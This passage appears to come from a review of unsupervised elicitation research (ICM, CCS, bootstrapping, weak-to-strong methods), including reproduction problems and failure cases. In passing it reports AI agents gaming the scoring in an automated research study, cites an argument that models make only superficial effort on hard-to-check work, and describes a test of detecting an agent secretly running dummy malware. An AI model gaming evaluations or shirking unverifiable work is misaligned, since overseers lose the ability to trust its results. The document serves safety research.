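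Shrivastava and colleagues also trained on more of GSM8K and Alpaca, since Wen and colleagues had used only a small part of each. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on golden labels rose by about ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start avoided the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. This agrees with the Claude 4 Sonnet result: with enough good labels, training teaches a model new things as well as eliciting what it already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size.

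### Leaked answers and failed reproductions

On TruthfulQA, ICM may have benefited from the golden labels. Each question comes with several proposed answers, and the consistency rule requires all the correct ones to share one label and all the wrong ones to share the other. Applying this rule requires knowing which answers belong together, and that information comes from the golden labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule forces ICM to label all four "True" or all four "False". If the model has learned that London is a capital, it gets the other three right as well. It might also reject all "True" just because the four answers contradict one another. Running ICM on a file without labels would not reveal this leak if the file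 still grouped the answers. Since removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, the leak probably explains a small part of the 90.9%, but the experiment was not fully unsupervised.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. Wen and his co-authors confirmed that the settings matched the paper's, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

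As a result, the follow-up compares its methods with scores copied from the ICM paper. Those scores came from prompts that ended in an unnecessary space, which makes Llama predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised the model's accuracy slightly with no examples and by more with randomly labelled examples. ICM might also have done better without it. A direct comparison would need a working copy of ICM and the same prompts for every method. The authors add that they ran all their tests under favourable conditions, with balanced datasets, objective answers and no competing feature more salient than the truth.

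### Later uses of ICM

Other researchers have since run ICM on different tasks without reporting such a collapse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, which shares a co-author, Shi Feng, with the ICM paper, used it to predict the opinions and preferences of particular groups, such as Brazilians or Republicans. A pretrained model labelled claims about how most members of a group would answer a question, and a chat model then used the labelled claims as examples. The researchers ran each search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score, which may have reduced the effect of bad runs.

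With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did about as well as labels taken from real survey answers. It scored 71.7% against 71.2% on opinions from 13 countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% on the opinions of American political groups. The results were also close on two tests of preferred replies and written answers. Smaller models recovered less on the international survey, typically half to two thirds of the gain from real labels. OLMo 3 7B, the weakest model, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

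The study's main contribution is a control for coherence. For each group, the authors changed ICM's labels at random until they had a less coherent set whose accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original. ICM's labels did better than the altered ones in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. This result matches the ICM paper's finding about random errors and extends it to many more models and quite different tasks.

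The size of the effect is less certain. Mahbub and colleagues write that on the international survey, the less coherent labels were no better than no examples, and ICM was about eight points ahead. But their detailed results give 63.9% for no examples, 67.0% for the less coherent labels and 71.7% for ICM, so the less coherent labels produced about 40% of ICM's improvement over no examples. The study doesn't compare ICM with bootstrapping, so it is evidence that coherent labels help, but not that ICM is needed to produce them.

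One of their smaller experiments added a few human answers. For each of the three countries where ICM did worst, they took four splits of the data, fixed the correct answer to the question ICM was least confident about in each, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. They take this as evidence for asking people about the questions where ICM is uncertain, but such a large change from so few labels could also mean that the search is unstable, especially since every run used the same random seed.

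In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments with four pretrained models. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, and more accurate than those of the chat versions. On ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels roughly matched fine-tuning on human labels, although the runs with human labels started from chat models and the ICM runs started from pretrained ones.

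Accuracy on these tests means agreement with the people who labelled them. High scores suggest that the models know common moral opinions well, which is useful for building an assistant. But the scores don't distinguish a model's best moral judgment from its knowledge of what people approve of. Alizadeh and colleagues did not include a control with equally accurate but less coherent labels, or a simpler method such as bootstrapping.

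They also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements about human rights, each naming a group of people, such as "poor people should have the right to own property". ICM made errors on 4.1% of them, compared with 9.9% for the chat models and 12.0% for the pretrained models. However, the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights for every group, so labelling every statement "True" would give a perfect score. ICM tends to repeat one label, which was a serious fault on Alpaca but could have helped it here.

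## When does it fail, and what human input is still needed?

Wen and colleagues designed one test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". The imagined person always preferred that poem, but the researchers told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

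Llama can recognize the word "sun", but nothing in the task points to that word, and it has nothing to do with how the model judges poems. Adding the sun to the task description would presumably have made the task trivial, and a few labelled pairs might also have been enough. People who want something unusual therefore have to describe it or give examples.

A worse failure occurs when the model understands the wanted concept but another concept is more salient to it. ICM may then label by that other concept, and the labels will be just as coherent as the true ones. Fabien Roger may have seen an early case of this. In a comment under the forum post by Wen and colleagues, he noted that his probe version of mutual predictability failed on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and suggested that an odd prompt format might have made the truth less salient.

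ICM's output would not reveal such a mistake, and a model trained on the wrong labels could be just as confident as one trained on correct ones. Researchers normally find these mistakes by comparing the labels with golden labels, but the tasks that motivate ICM have none.

People could still check a sample of the labels by hand. This would work well for the poems, because random labels would match the person's taste on ten pairs in a row only about once in a thousand tries. But if the wrong concept agrees with the truth on 95% of the questions that people can judge, a check of 20 labels would find no disagreements 36% of the time, and one or two disagreements could be mistaken for ordinary errors.

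Widely held false beliefs are the hardest case, because what people generally believe matches the truth on most questions that anyone can check, and where it doesn't, a human checker would approve the false label. ICM's high accuracy on TruthfulQA shows that a pretrained model can reject many common misconceptions, but better-informed writers have corrected those misconceptions at length. If experts share a mistake, the model may never have read a correction.

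### Concepts more salient than the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and co-authors tested what happens when a dataset contains such a rival concept. They tested CCS, other probes, and bootstrapping, which is related to ICM but needs less compute. They did not test ICM or fine-tuning. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, using a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The unsupervised probes had an advantage because the researchers used whichever reading of "true" and "false" gave the better result.

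In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense changed it by less than two.

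A ten-point drop in accuracy can mean that a method often deferred to the professor. If a method that was normally right 80% of the time followed the professor on a third of the problems, its accuracy would fall to 70%. A small model may have learned that deferring to a professor about school maths is often sensible, but elicitation is supposed to bring out what the model can work out for itself, and these methods didn't reliably separate that from someone else's opinion.

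The next test used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers mostly matched the political labels. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, all but one group of methods still matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones.

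This result is more troubling than the poem test because the prompt explicitly named the intended concept. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to tell whether many of the statements are true, which would make it easier to label them by political leaning. A larger model might do better.

Bootstrapping did better on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, bootstrapping was the only unsupervised or easy-to-hard method whose labels matched explicitness clearly better than toxicity. Since it's the closest of these methods to ICM, the probes' failures may not all carry over to ICM.

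### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

The ICM benchmarks contain a reasonable mix of true and false claims, but a developer looking for rare misbehaviour would have mostly harmless examples and couldn't rebalance them without knowing which were harmful.

When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS only on incorrect GSM8K solutions, it did at least as well as on balanced data, but it did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. The first result is surprising in theory because CCS normalizes the "Yes" and "No" texts separately. If every claim in the dataset is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so the normalization should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words.

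A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe sequences, an AI agent was honestly working on its assigned task, and in the malicious ones it was secretly trying to download and run dummy malware. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. No method trained on data that was 99% or 100% safe exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.67 with the smaller model.

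In the forum version of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

ICM could be especially vulnerable to imbalanced data because it tends to repeat one label. If 99% of the sequences are safe, labelling them all "safe" breaks no contradiction rule and is 99% accurate, but it misses every attack.

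Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know, and a good method should then give a score near the middle. To test this, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They measured confidence on the maths relative to the politics as

½ · Var(M) / (½ · Var(M) + ½ · Var(P) + ¼ · (m − p)²)

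Var(M) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for maths and politics, and m and p are their averages. The result is close to 1 if the political scores cluster around the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. If the two averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means that the variance of the political scores was more than two thirds that of the maths scores. So the methods scored value judgments in much the same way as maths solutions.

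The methods failed in different ways. CCS had learned to separate maths from politics, a contrast that a real dataset might not contain. Bootstrapping was accurate on the maths but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the blog version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). The political questions had no correct answers, and feeding the model's answers back to it produced a consistent political position instead.

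The two "hopes" in the title are ways to rescue these methods. One is to combine many probes, since at least one might track the truth even if another concept is more salient. The other is to use labelled easy examples alongside unlabelled hard ones, so that the easy labels rule out the wrong concepts. The researchers tried several versions, including a probe trained on both the CCS loss and easy labels, and groups of up to 256 probes weighted by their accuracy on the easy task.

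These combinations helped only in some cases. On LIAR, only groups of probes based on principal component analysis avoided labelling by political leaning, and they didn't solve the similar problem on Civil Comments. Cluster-norm, a modified normalization proposed in 2024, made no appreciable difference when the researchers tried it against the professor's opinion. The researchers didn't study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

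Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden in real use. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Good results on GSM8K would be little evidence of how well the method worked, and developers might not find out that it had failed until something had gone badly wrong.

### What people still provide

People still give ICM a task description and contradiction rules, and the description can be very short. For the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, it was the single claim that one output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another.

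Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a constitution, a set of written principles for how a model should behave. For each principle, ICM would label which of two replies follows it better. Developers would train a reward model on those labels and then use it to train the assistant. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as they intended. Wen and colleagues say in the announcement that combining ICM with human input of this kind "may eventually enable us to align superhuman models".

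The paper's ethics statement cites the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment as evidence that this combination could work. But that experiment used the one-line description, and another reward model judged the result. The experiment did not test whether a model trained with ICM would follow a detailed constitution, or whether people could detect when the model misread it.

The LIAR test suggests that misreadings are a real risk, since "factually correct" is about as clear as a principle can be. People would therefore have to catch the misreadings that the wording doesn't prevent. Checking an interpretation may take less work than labelling a whole dataset, because people could concentrate on examples where two plausible readings give different labels. But they would first need to think of the wrong reading, and then judge those examples correctly.

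When people can't judge the examples alone, Wen and colleagues suggest scalable oversight, in which other models help people judge them. ICM would then reduce the number of human judgments needed but still depend on some of them being right.

Those judgments may be hardest to get right in alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AI agents to do this research will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also warns that the agents may make the same mistakes as each other because they share weights, data and training methods. That would make it less useful to have one copy of a model check another's work.

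### Wen's exchange about superhuman tasks

Wen discussed this problem in 2026 in the comments under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a forum post arguing that AI models often make only a superficial effort on work that is hard to check. One suggestion there was to build more training tasks for AI alignment researchers, modelled on a study in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong generalization.

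Another commenter asked how this would help once the agents outperformed people. As long as people produce better research than the models, their work provides a standard to train towards. After that, people become the weak supervisors, because they can no longer reliably judge how good the research is or whether a model is using its full ability.

A commenter asked how training on other kinds of tasks would solve the problem unless someone designed the tasks for that purpose. Wen answered by distinguishing elicitation from scalable oversight, and claimed that elicitation methods can scale to superhuman tasks. The commenter had not denied this, and agreed that the methods are mainly for such tasks.

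Wen replied by asking whether the commenter thought that elicitation methods discovered on some tasks would fail to generalize to others. He also pointed out that some superhuman tasks, such as predicting research results, have objective answers that don't depend on human judgment. People may be bad at predicting how an experiment will turn out, but once someone has run it, the result can serve as a label.

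This is a practical way to test elicitation beyond human ability. If the experiments are new, it is also better than the blog-post task, because the model can't have read the results. It doesn't cover questions that no experiment settles, such as whether a long argument for a system's safety is sound. For those, Wen's case depends on methods generalizing from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. The study that prompted the exchange gives some early evidence on how well methods transfer.

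### Are weak labels worth keeping?

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the problem Burns and colleagues posed in 2023. The strong model was a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and its supervisor was an older Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand. Three of the methods trained the strong model on all the weak labels, on only the confident ones, or to write critiques that helped the weak supervisor. The fourth was a simple form of unsupervised elicitation that discarded the weak labels and relied on the strong model's own unprompted judgments. The best of the four recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23), so unsupervised elicitation did no better than that here, although it did not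 use ICM's full search.

Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings, and reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents sometimes gamed the scoring, and the authors recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used both CCS and the weak labels:

1. Train a CCS probe on the strong model's activations, without labels.
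2. Use the weak labels to decide which side of the probe means "better". This works if they are right more often than not.
3. Give more weight to examples where the probe and the weak label agree, and very little to those where they disagree.
4. Train the strong model on the reweighted examples.
5. Adjust the model further so that its predictions are confident and remain consistent when the two replies swap places.

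The method then averages the predictions of 16 models trained this way, leaving out the extremes. Its result suggests that labels too inaccurate to copy can still be worth keeping, because the strong model's own representations help identify the ones that are probably wrong.

The methods had mixed results on other tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method from the chat task reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding with only its settings changed. Another method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. That second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

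Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong and combines the supervisor's labels with the strong model's own preferences. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They found that the pretrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

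These results favour combining weak labels with unsupervised signals, at least when the labels are better than chance and their errors differ from the strong model's. The small Qwen supervisor probably made many of its mistakes through lack of ability, so the strong model could help expose them. Human mistakes are different because they also appear in the strong model's training data. If a false belief is common among the human labellers and highly salient to the model, the labels and the unsupervised signal will agree on the wrong answer, and a method that relies on agreement will give that answer more weight.
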